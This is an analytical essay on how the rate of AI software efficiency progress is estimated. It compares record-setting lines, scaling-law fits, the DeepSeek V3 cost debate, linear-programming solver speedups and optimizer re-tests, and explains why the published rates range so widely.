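If software does improve, the bias is smaller but does not disappear. A series tends to start with an ordinary model and then move to unusually efficient ones. After that, the records fall at about the same pace as the compute of typical models. The initial drop from ordinary to unusually efficient models happens only once, so it biases the rate less the longer the series continues.

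Choosing the lowest value also selects for errors. If a database understates a model's compute, the model may set a false record and steepen the line. If it overstates the compute, the model usually drops out, but a model that was the first to reach the level stays in and also steepens the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× per year because of a few models with wrong estimates, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He checked several influential models by hand and corrected their figures.

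The AlexNet series has the same bias. Sixteen designs with a spread of 0.63 orders of magnitude would produce an apparent 1.4× per year over seven years, not far below the measured 1.7×. But the designs that set no records help show that the progress was real. The six designs that needed the least compute all date from 2017 or later, and the other ten from 2016 or earlier. If release order had nothing to do with efficiency, the chance of such a clean split would be about one in 8,000. Fitting a line only to record-setters discards this kind of evidence.

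### The dispute over Scher's method

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, largely determined Scher's results. Many people believe the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. Shah accepted that later models caught up with them using far less compute, but he thought this should be reported separately from how fast developers catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, since a single average would describe neither.

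Scher had already tested how much each series depended on individual models. He removed one record-setter at a time, worked out the new records and fitted the line again. Without Grok 3, the slope for a score of 45 was still 3.5 orders of magnitude per year, or about 3,000×. Llama 3.1-405B appeared in only one series and was not the most influential model in it. After Shah's objection, Scher reran the whole analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

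Shah conceded his claim about the two models was wrong. He still thought a fall from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude was large for what was probably the effect of Grok 3 alone. Scher agreed that missing data might have made the Grok 3 series too steep. OpenAI's o1 reached a similar level earlier, perhaps with less compute, but nobody had a good estimate of its compute. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 might not have set a record.

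Most slopes stayed high whichever single model Scher removed, and he took this as evidence that outliers were not the main cause of the high rates. But in the short series, removing one model can change the rate greatly. For a score of 40, removing one of six models can raise the rate from 16× to about 17,000× per year. For a score of 10, which has only three record-setters, the possible results run from 1.2× to 10 million×. The rates change much less in the three series that span more than two years. For a score of 15, for example, the rate stays between 8× and 13×.

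Shah also objected to the method itself. It cannot give a rate below 1×, yet its results ranged from 1.15× to more than 19,000×, or to 10^16 and beyond with Grok 4. Shah considered the method unreliable mainly because of this spread and its sensitivity to choices that should hardly matter, rather than because of the number of models. Scher replied that he was not confident in any particular figure either. His overall estimate was 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. But he thought the results were high enough to rule out his earlier belief in 3×, which came from research on pre-training alone.

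Shah also considered 3× too low for catch-up progress, but he expected Scher's method to overestimate it because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so they use more compute when they run and need less in training. More data points of the same kind would not remove any of these biases. The two researchers' forecasts for September 2026 were fairly close.

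### Twelve Llama models

Ho and colleagues also fitted a line directly to the models that had set records for low compute, in each capability band with at least three such models. Across ten bands, the results ranged from 2× to 400× per year, with a median of about 10×. They put these results in an appendix because they considered them less reliable than their main estimate of 6× per year.

Neighbouring bands can give very different rates. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 on the paper's capability scale gives 300× per year, and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10×. The two bands share two-thirds of their range, so shifting the boundaries by 0.1 changes the estimate thirtyfold.

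Scher did not accept Ho and colleagues' reason for preferring their main estimate, which was that the direct method had too little data. He pointed out that the direct method used more models than a crucial step of the main one. That step estimates k, the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, from only twelve Llama models, four from each of three families.

| Family | k | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
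|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The central estimate of 6× uses the average k of the three families. LLaMA 3.1's low k raises this estimate. Ho and colleagues say they are suspicious of that value, but they found no strong reason to leave the family out. The intervals in the table don't include the uncertainty about each family's k. If we treat the three families as a random sample of all possible training recipes, the 95% interval for the average k is about 0.06 to 0.27. With record capability rising by 0.55 units a year and compute growing 5× a year, the rate of software progress could then be anywhere from about 1.5× to more than 1,000× per year.

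The paper also estimates k in other ways. Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, and gives about 5× per year. Using all models with known compute gives 2.7×, with an interval of 1.1× to 6.5×. This estimate uses many more data points, but it is biased towards a low rate. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so fitting a line through all of them attributes to compute some of the gains from software. A regression on compute and release date together gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×, but it also has trouble separating the effects of compute and software, which rose at the same time.

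These methods share much of their data, so their rough agreement on several-fold yearly progress is weaker evidence than agreement across separate datasets would be. Their estimates also differ too much to settle whether the rate is closer to 3× or 20× per year.

### Rates from two models

With only two models, the yearly rate is R^(1/T), where R is the compute saving and T is the number of years between the models. A short gap therefore magnifies any error in the saving. The table shows the rates implied by several pairs of models, and what those rates would be if the true saving were half or twice the estimate.

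| Older and newer model | Saving | Gap | Yearly factor | With half or twice the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44× | 7 years | 1.7× | 1.6× to 1.9× |
| Seq2Seq, Transformer (translation) | 61× | 3 years | 3.9× | 3.1× to 5.0× |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero (Go) | 8× | 1 year | 8× | 4× to 16× |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11× | 7.5 months | 47× | 15× to 140× |
| OpenAI Five, its retrained version (Dota 2) | 5× | 2 months | 16,000× | 240× to 1 million× |
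| Grok 4, GPT-5 | 5× | 1 month | 240 million× | 60,000× to 1 trillion× |

The savings differ by a factor of about 12, but the gaps differ by a factor of 84. The implied rate rises at every step down the table as the gap gets shorter. This is partly because of which pairs people choose to discuss. A newer model that saves 10% of the compute attracts little attention, so the well-known examples mostly show savings of fivefold or more, and any such pair released a month apart will imply an absurd rate.

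Over such short gaps, a one-month difference in dates greatly changes the inferred rate. Hernandez and Brown's paper says that the retrained version of OpenAI Five came two months after the original, while OpenAI's summary says three. A three-month gap gives a yearly factor of 625× instead of 16,000×. The saving is also uncertain, because the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, and some of the extra compute went into adapting to those changes.

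Scher used the two Qwen models to check his result. Both come from Alibaba, which removes one source of variation, and the newer model is also more capable. They imply a rate of 47× per year, close to his weighted average of 57×. But he chose the pair partly because both models were near the record for efficiency when they came out. The newer one also reasons before it answers, and it produced about seven times as much text on the same benchmarks. Running it therefore uses up some of the compute that Alibaba saved in training.

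In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho treats both the GPT-5 comparison and Scher's 30,000× as obvious outliers, and contrasts them with a pair of models about five years apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts the better score into a compute saving using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's older models. This gives roughly 2× to 5× per year.

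A range of 2× to 5× per year is narrow for a comparison of just two models, and it is narrow only because the models came out five years apart. Over five years, 2× per year adds up to a 32-fold saving and 5× to about 3,100-fold, so the total saving is uncertain by a factor of almost 100. Taking the fifth root reduces this to a factor of 2.5 in the yearly rate. If the models had come out a month apart, the same uncertainty about the saving would have made the yearly rate uncertain by a factor of about 10^24.

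## Why do hundreds of models still leave a wide range?

Hernandez and Brown's rate, based on six image classifiers, has a 95% interval of 1.5× to 1.9× per year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the rate for language models from about 231 models and got 1.8× to 6.3×. The second estimate is less precise, despite the larger dataset, because the effect of software was harder to isolate. Hernandez and Brown compared classifiers at the same accuracy, so the reduction in compute measured software progress directly. The language models differ in date, size, training data and performance, so Ho and colleagues had to use a statistical model to estimate how much of the improvement came from software.

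### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They collected the models' scores on three standard bodies of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank) from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that always narrowed the next token down to 20 equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 20. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, L.

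A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models grow. The study adds the date to one:

L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training set, and t is years since a reference date. The exponentials represent software progress, so after t years a model performs as if it had e^(at) times as many parameters and e^(bt) times as much data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the halving time is ln 2/(a + b).

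The fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× per year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval comes from a bootstrap, in which the researchers drew 100 random samples from their dataset, allowing repeats, and fitted the formula to each one. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Only two or three of the 100 results lie beyond each end, so the ends are rough estimates.

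Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× per year for the same study, which is three times as wide as the published one on a logarithmic scale. The new interval reflects updated data, while the central estimate is still 3×. The researcher Parker Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but according to Ho it made little difference to the numbers.

### Compute and date rise together

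Developers trained larger models every year and also improved their methods every year. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute every six months, or 4× per year. If every model lay exactly on that trend, no number of models could separate the two causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss falls by about 10% a year in total:

| If ten times the compute lowers the loss by | Effective compute must have grown | Which leaves for software |
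|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7.4× per year | 1.8× per year |
| 9% | 12× per year | 3× per year |
| 7% | 28× per year | 7× per year |

All three rows fit the same data equally well.

Later models tend to use more compute, which makes the effects of compute and date hard to separate. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Recent models that are small and old models that were large for their time help separate the two effects. If the correlation between date and the logarithm of compute is r, the variance of the estimated effects is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with no correlation. With r = 0.9, 231 models give about as much information about these effects as 44 models with no correlation between compute and date. With r = 0.95, they give about as much as 23.

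More models of the usual kind help, but a few unusual ones would help more, such as a 2014 design trained with 2023 levels of compute. The dataset has no such models. Extrapolating the fitted rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a compute saving of about 22,000×, yet Ho and colleagues do not observe a saving of even 10,000× in their data. They think early researchers are unlikely to have trained models with enough compute to show one.

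The fit also separates the two kinds of efficiency poorly. Its central estimates attribute nearly all the progress to better use of data and very little to better use of parameters. Neither effect is statistically significant by itself, though the total is, because bootstrap samples that give a high value for one tend to give a low or negative value for the other. In his later essay, Ho says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes made better use of parameters the main source of progress instead, while the total was much more stable.

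Even the overall rate of progress is hard to estimate precisely without the whole dataset. When Ho and colleagues left out the transformers, leaving 127 models, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, much as before, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that software got worse, so 127 models were too few to establish that it had improved at all.

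### Fewer independent models than the count suggests

One paper, on Meta's OPT models, supplied 14 of the models Ho and colleagues first collected. Models from one paper usually share a recipe and a test procedure, so their errors are correlated. The main analysis therefore kept at most three from each paper.

A second analysis kept all the models and estimated the correlation between errors within a paper at about 0.45. It bootstrapped by resampling whole papers instead of single models. The estimated halving time was 8.1 months, with an interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months, which is equivalent to progress of 1.8× to 18× per year. The slow end of that range is almost the same as in the main analysis, but the fast end is nearly three times as high.

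With a correlation of 0.45 between models from the same paper, the average of 14 such models is about as precise as the average of two independent ones, and no number of models from one paper could match more than 2.2 independent ones. The OPT models are more useful for estimating the effect of size, because they vary in size but share a training recipe.

A newer and larger dataset has the same weakness. Mertens and colleagues used 809 models, but many of these are modified versions of others. They found training-data figures for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the models on their main source, a public leaderboard. They also grouped release dates into three periods. They estimate that shared software progress cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5× between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), or about 3.5× per year between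 the midpoints of those periods. But in their estimates, the whole gain came between the first and second periods.

The rate also depends on which developers are in the sample. Mertens and colleagues publish coefficients for smaller groups of models. Applying the same calculation to these gives 1.6× per year for the 122 models from major developers, 11× for the half of those models with the most compute, and 1.4× for the other half. All these rates come from one dataset and one benchmark.

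### Missing figures and changing tests

The 2024 study's main analysis counts each training set once, although developers often train a model on the same data several times. Ho and colleagues also tried counting every token seen in training, but the number of passes is unknown for around 90 models. Dropping those models gave a halving time of 3.5 months, or 11× per year. Keeping them and assuming a single pass for each gave 9.1 months, or 2.5× per year. The yearly factor therefore differed more than fourfold depending on how they handled the missing figures.

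Perplexity scores are not fully comparable either. By the study's estimate, a year of software progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, and reversing a quirk in how WikiText-103 splits text into words can lower it by about as much. Splitting words into smaller pieces lowered one older model's perplexity by about 30%. Such choices only add noise if they vary at random, but if newer papers tend to make the more favourable ones, the lower scores look like software progress. Ho and colleagues think this could inflate their estimate somewhat, but they also think changes in testing are too small to explain most of the improvement.

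### The curve carries part of the answer

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of their formula. They tested each one by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest, and predicting the missing model's loss. The best variants were almost tied. The one they chose had an average squared error of 0.0486, and the best had 0.0485. Pooling the top ten gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. This interval corresponds to progress of 1.6× to about 250× per year and is far wider than the interval from the chosen formula alone.

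The test could still rule out a bad formula. A simpler variant used only total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. It gave halving times of one to five months, but its average squared error was about 15 times as large. Variants that assumed no software progress also did clearly worse than the leading ones. The data are good evidence that software improved, but they are not enough to determine which formula describes the improvement, and the estimated rate depends on the formula.

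Erdil and Besiroglu had met the same difficulty two years earlier in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They fitted the ImageNet accuracy of 124 image classifiers, again with at most three from each paper. Their formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. They estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, or about 1.4× to 10× per year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that this interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

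Several very different sets of constants fitted the classifiers almost equally well. Depending on the formula, the fit jumped from one set to another in 2% to 5% of the bootstrap samples. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions about the constants to keep the fit stable. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early models to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each year. They warn that this assumption is not evidence that the rate was constant.

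The results also depend on the accuracy level. An appendix gives a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and only 0.67 months for 88%. Older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so nearly any later success at that level looks like an enormous reduction in compute. More classifiers would not change this, because the rate differs between accuracy levels under such a formula.

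### Whitfill's objection

Both studies assume that software quality depends only on the date, so that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given moment. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ, and that they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. The first point is hard to dispute, since Mertens and colleagues find that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

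The resulting bias can make the estimate of software progress too low or too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the improvement from their methods to the data, and the estimate is too low. But a laboratory with much better methods may need less data to release the leading model. The fit then underestimates the benefit of extra data, and the estimate of software progress is too high.

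Whitfill works out the bias for a simplified case in which data are the only input:

bias = −(g + h) · c/(V + c)

Here g is the true yearly growth in data efficiency and h is the yearly growth in training-set size, both in logarithms. The covariance c measures the extent to which labs with better software use more data than other labs at the same date. V is the variation in training-set size that remains after removing the trend over time.

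The number of models does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of the same kind does not change the bias. Collinearity makes the bias worse because V gets smaller as the models lie closer to the common trend, and a given c then distorts the rate more.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and training-set sizes from the 2024 study. He set the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year. The fit gave an average of 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The post *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, which introduces the note, puts the largest error at about fourfold in either direction. These figures depend on how much the laboratories differ in the simulation, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

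Whitfill also offers some evidence that the real bias is large. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 study's fit gives 0.04. Since the estimated rate is inversely proportional to β, his first-pass estimate is that the study overstates progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the logarithm of the growth rate by nine would reduce 2.7× per year to about 1.1×. In his essay, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

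The factor of nine is hard to accept as it stands, though. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap between the exponents, and they think it may come from the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes over much of that range.

By Whitfill's own equations, a biased fit still gets the total improvement over time right but divides it wrongly between data and software. If β were really 0.37, growth of about 12% a year in training sets would explain all the improvement. Training sets grew much faster, so software would have had to get worse. The two exponents therefore probably describe different curves, so one cannot simply replace the other. This weakens the case for a ninefold error. It does not weaken the general objection, because nobody knows how strongly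 software quality and compute are correlated across laboratories, or even in which direction.

### Errors that shrink and errors that remain

Random errors, such as a wrong parameter count for one model or an unusually lucky training run, mostly cancel across many independent models. Collinearity makes the remaining uncertainty larger, but that uncertainty still shrinks as the number of models grows.

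A systematic error shifts the figures for many models in the same direction, and it biases the estimated rate of progress if it changes over time. If every compute figure in a dataset is half the true value, the fitted line is too low but its slope is correct. Now suppose the figures are right for the oldest models but omit half the compute of the newest, perhaps because they leave out post-training. In a dataset spanning two years, this would overstate progress by a factor of about 1.4 per year, whether there were ten models or a thousand. Over nine years, the same omission would overstate it by a factor of only 1.08 per year.

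Adding models reduces random error but not bias. The interval that Ho and colleagues published implies a standard error of about 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, and Whitfill's simulation with a correlation of −0.5 has a bias of about 0.21. The typical error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.25. Four times as many independent models would halve the random part but reduce the total only to 0.22, and no number of models could bring it below 0.21.

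The choice of formula is another source of systematic error. More data can show that a formula predicts badly, as it did with the compute-only variant. But if several formulas predict the existing models equally well and give different rates of progress, data from more models of the same kind may never be enough to choose between them.

### The published rates side by side

The table gives the main estimates, converted to yearly factors. It includes a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that Ho lists in his essay. The intervals for Hernandez and Brown and for Mertens and colleagues are calculated from their published figures. The calculation for Mertens and colleagues treats the errors in the software and compute coefficients as independent.

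| Study | Data | Method | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 6 record-setting image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Line through records | 1.7× | 1.5× to 1.9× |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) | 124 image classifiers | Statistical model | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), as published | About 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a date | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
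| The same study, later account | Updated data | Scaling law with a date | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher (2025) | At most 8 record-setting language models per score level, 2023–2025 | Lines through records | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× (his own 80% range, around a guess of 20×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Capability trend and 12 Llama models | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× across model families |
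| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Language models | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Training experiments at up to 10^18 FLOP | Extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× | Not given |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | Regression with developer effects | 3.5× | 1.6× to 7× |

*The Closing Window* cites central estimates from this literature ranging from 3× to 60× per year, a range that leaves out the uncertainty within each study. These differences strongly affect forecasts. In Tadepalli's simulations of AI speeding up its own research, progress never becomes self-sustaining in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains, but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

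Ho's best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, is about 10× per year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This is higher than most of the estimates in the table, partly because it covers all training compute, including post-training. The published studies capture little of the progress in post-training, and Ho's list of estimates includes a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on some benchmarks. He also doubts it is a coincidence that different methods all suggest rapid progress, and notes that figures from AI companies are consistent with this. His comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives a lower rate but still supports severalfold progress per year.

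The essay also gives reasons to doubt a rate as high as 10× per year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho does not think their designs differ enough to explain such a large gain. Better training data and methods that save more compute at larger scales could explain part of it, but he is not sure they explain the rest. He also suspects that developers' tuning for benchmarks makes measured progress look somewhat faster than it is.

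Ho does not derive the 10× from a calculation, and he says his answer might change from one day to the next. Most of the methods he compares rely on the same kinds of public data, so they could share a bias. His range allows for such errors, though. If his uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, his 95% range is about 0.9× to 120× per year, which is wider than any statistically fitted interval in the table.

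## What can one breakthrough say about the rate?

When a new model matches an older one with a fraction of the compute, software progress may have sped up. It may also have taken one large step and then continued at its old pace. Or it may have done neither, and the new model looks so much more efficient only because the older one was inefficient or one of the compute figures is wrong. A faster pace and a single step lead to very different forecasts, but one new model is consistent with both.

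### A jump or a steeper slope

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale until some date t₀. After that date, a jump lowers the line by J orders of magnitude, and a change of slope adds d to the yearly rate r:

log₁₀ F(t) = log₁₀ F₀ − r·t − J − d·(t − t₀)

A model released at time t₁ then lies J + d·(t₁ − t₀) below the old line. This distance is a single measurement, but J and d are both unknown, so many combinations of them fit it exactly.

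Suppose the old rate of progress was 0.5 orders of magnitude, or 3.2×, per year. Six months after the last record, a model appears that needs 3.2× less compute than the old trend predicts for its date. If this is a one-time jump, the rate is still 3.2× per year. If the slope changed at the time of the last record, the rate has risen to 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32×, per year. The two forecasts for the following year differ by a factor of ten.

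Most software improvements are one-time gains. For example, a developer can save compute by fixing a wasteful training setting, but only once. Steady progress consists of many such gains, so one more isn't evidence that the rate has changed unless the gain is unusually large.

A simple test is to convert the gain into months of progress at the old rate. In a field that improves by a factor of R per year, a gain of G equals 12 · log G / log R months. For example, a 3× gain in a field that improves 3× per year equals one year of progress.

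| Gain | At 2× per year | At 3× per year | At 10× per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3× | 19 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10× | 40 months | 25 months | 12 months |
| 30× | 59 months | 37 months | 18 months |

The next step is to compare the saving in compute with the age of the model that the new one matches. A tenfold saving over a two-year-old model is about what a trend of 3× per year predicts. The same saving puts the field 16 months ahead of a trend of 2× per year and 12 months behind one of 10× per year. How surprising a breakthrough is therefore depends on the previous rate of progress, which is uncertain.

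### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to leading US models on some tasks. DeepSeek reported 2,788,000 hours of training on Nvidia's H800 chips. Gregory Allen cites this figure in testimony to the US House science committee, with an estimated price of $2 per hour, which comes to about $5.6 million. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and many people took the low cost as a sign that the economics of AI had changed.

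Dario Amodei, who heads DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, disagreed. According to Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". His argument has three steps:

1. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 came close to the performance of US models that were 7 to 10 months older.
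2. The cost of a given capability falls by about 4× per year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount that Amodei puts at a factor of two in compute. V3 would therefore be on trend if it had cost about 8 times less than Sonnet.

Amodei does not give Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, V3 cost five times less, or 2.5 times less after correcting for its lower quality. A 2.5-fold reduction would take eight months at 4× per year, which matches the actual gap between the models. It would take 11 months at the 2.7× per year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, which is still close to the gap. At 1.68× per year, it would take 21 months, and V3 would have been about a year ahead of trend. The 1.68× rate comes from Hernandez and Brown's six image classifiers, and Amodei cites it as his team's estimate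 from 2020.

The comparison does not confirm the 4× either. Sonnet's cost could have been anywhere from $20 million to $50 million, which would imply a rate of roughly 2× to 8× per year, before allowing for error in the factor of two. Amodei calls his 4× a guess. He also has a stake in the conclusion, since he argues in the essay that DeepSeek's success does not undermine US controls on chip exports.

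A forum post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes the figure of 4× a year. That rate would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, which the post's author finds far too high for changes to algorithms. The author, who has no experience of training language models, suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, until engineers restore it to 60%. The company would be double counting if it recorded this repair as a 1.5× software gain and also counted all the new chips as extra compute.

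The most dramatic comparisons were wrong whatever the trend was, because they compared the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, which he values at around $1 billion. Spending on research and failed experiments doesn't count as training compute for either V3 or Sonnet.

R1 is even weaker evidence of a faster rate. In Amodei's view, it essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. Developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach models to reason at length, and spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million still brought large gains. Several companies with strong base models could therefore produce a good reasoning model cheaply. Reasoning models as a group may have broken the earlier trend, but R1 was cheap mostly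 because this kind of training was still new.

### 43,000× from one planning problem

Optimisation software is an older case with a longer record to check against. In 2010, the US president's council of science advisers, PCAST, argued that better algorithms had outpaced faster processors in many areas. Its main numerical example came from linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, under linear constraints. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement to processors and a factor of 43,000 to algorithms.

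The algorithmic figure is a real measurement. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes what appears to be the same problem, with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. He ran three versions of the CPLEX solver on one computer:

| Version | Time to solve | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1× |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480× |
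| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500× |

This works out to 2.0× per year, and the pace was nearly the same before and after 1997. The series has three points over 15 years, with hardware held fixed, so it looks like good evidence of a steady rate, but only for one problem.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold et al., 2022) compared, for each problem, the fastest of the leading commercial solvers from around 2001 with the fastest of the recent ones, running both on the same modern computer. Old and new solvers could both solve 56 of the 60 linear problems within 24 hours, and on these the new ones were about 9 times faster on average. For mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, the new solvers were about 50 times faster on average, based on 105 of 339 problems.

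The table converts these results and several earlier ones to yearly rates. Koch and colleagues summarise the earlier surveys in their paper.

| Problems | Period | Gain from software | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear planning problem | 1988–2003 | 43,500× | 2.0× |
| Linear problems, early survey | 1987–2001 | about 1,000× | 1.6× |
| 677 linear problems | 1997–2001 | 2.3× | 1.2× |
| 56 linear problems | 2001–2020 | 9× | 1.1× |
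| 105 mixed-integer problems | 2001–2020 | 50× | 1.2× |

The planning problem's rate is higher than the 1.1× for 2001–2020 partly because the periods differ and progress in linear programming slowed down. Bixby writes in his slides that there has been little since 2004. The choice of problem also matters, since the early survey covers almost the same years as the planning problem but found a total gain about 40 times smaller. Large problems gained the most. Between 1997 and 2001, the average speedup was 2.3×, but it was over 20× for problems with more than 500,000 rows. The planning problem is nearly that large, and its rate in those years was close to the rate for large problems.

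The speedup from better software varies widely between problems. Koch and colleagues list nine examples that they ran with old software on an old computer and new software on a new one. The total speedups range from 33× to 43,725×, of which hardware accounts for a factor of about 20. A rate of progress inferred from just one of these examples would therefore depend heavily on which one was chosen.

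The averages understate progress because they leave out problems that the old software could not solve at all, which made up 149 of the 240 problems in the most recent test collection. But there is no obvious way to include them. Koch and colleagues show that the average speedup on this collection could be 37×, 335× or 8,125×, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failing to solve a problem. They prefer to report the speedup on problems that both generations of software can solve, and to count the newly solvable problems separately.

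Multiplying successive gains can also give a very different total from a direct comparison. The science advisers' second example was an algorithmic improvement of about 30,000× in mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008. Bixby's slides give 29,530× as the cumulative gain from successive versions of CPLEX over the same years. A study by Andrea Lodi, which Koch and colleagues cite, compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly, apparently on the same collection of problems, and found an average speedup of 68×. This understates the speedup because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit. Multiplying the gains between successive versions partly avoids this problem, but any bias in the individual comparisons accumulates.

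The broader surveys also weaken the advisers' conclusion about hardware. In the advisers' example, algorithms contributed 43 times as much as processors. Koch and colleagues find that hardware contributed more than algorithms for linear problems (20× against 9×) but less for mixed-integer ones (20× against 50×). For SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which new software on 1999 hardware did about as well as old software on modern hardware.

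Progress on one problem tends to come in stages. At first no program can solve it, then a new method makes it solvable, and after years of steady improvement it becomes too easy to measure further gains. A rate estimated from a single problem therefore depends on which stages the data cover. Hernandez and Brown point out that progress in linear programming looks smooth partly because the usual measure pools many problems of varying difficulty. They also note that their benchmark came from the head of a solver company, who had an incentive to show large gains.

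### Why announced gains shrink

AI researchers often claim that a new method cuts training compute by some factor. Many of these claims concern the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and papers have proposed replacements that are supposedly 1.4 to 2 times as fast, or in one case three times.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these alternatives against AdamW. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, on between one and eight times the standard amount of data for each size. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped, and they extrapolated the best settings to the largest. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast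 on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

Weak baselines account for much of the difference. Many of the earlier papers had used AdamW with settings copied from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could double AdamW's speed on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer with well-chosen settings could therefore appear twice as fast without being any better. Some comparisons also stopped partway through training, and an optimizer that leads at that point can fall behind by the end.

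At 3× per year, a real 2× gain would be worth almost eight months of progress, while a gain of 1.1× is worth one month. But the re-test isn't conclusive either. A similar study by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in tuning and in how much data each training step processes. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model than any in the re-test, also chose a variant of Muon, one of the alternative optimizers, presumably because they expected it to help at that scale.

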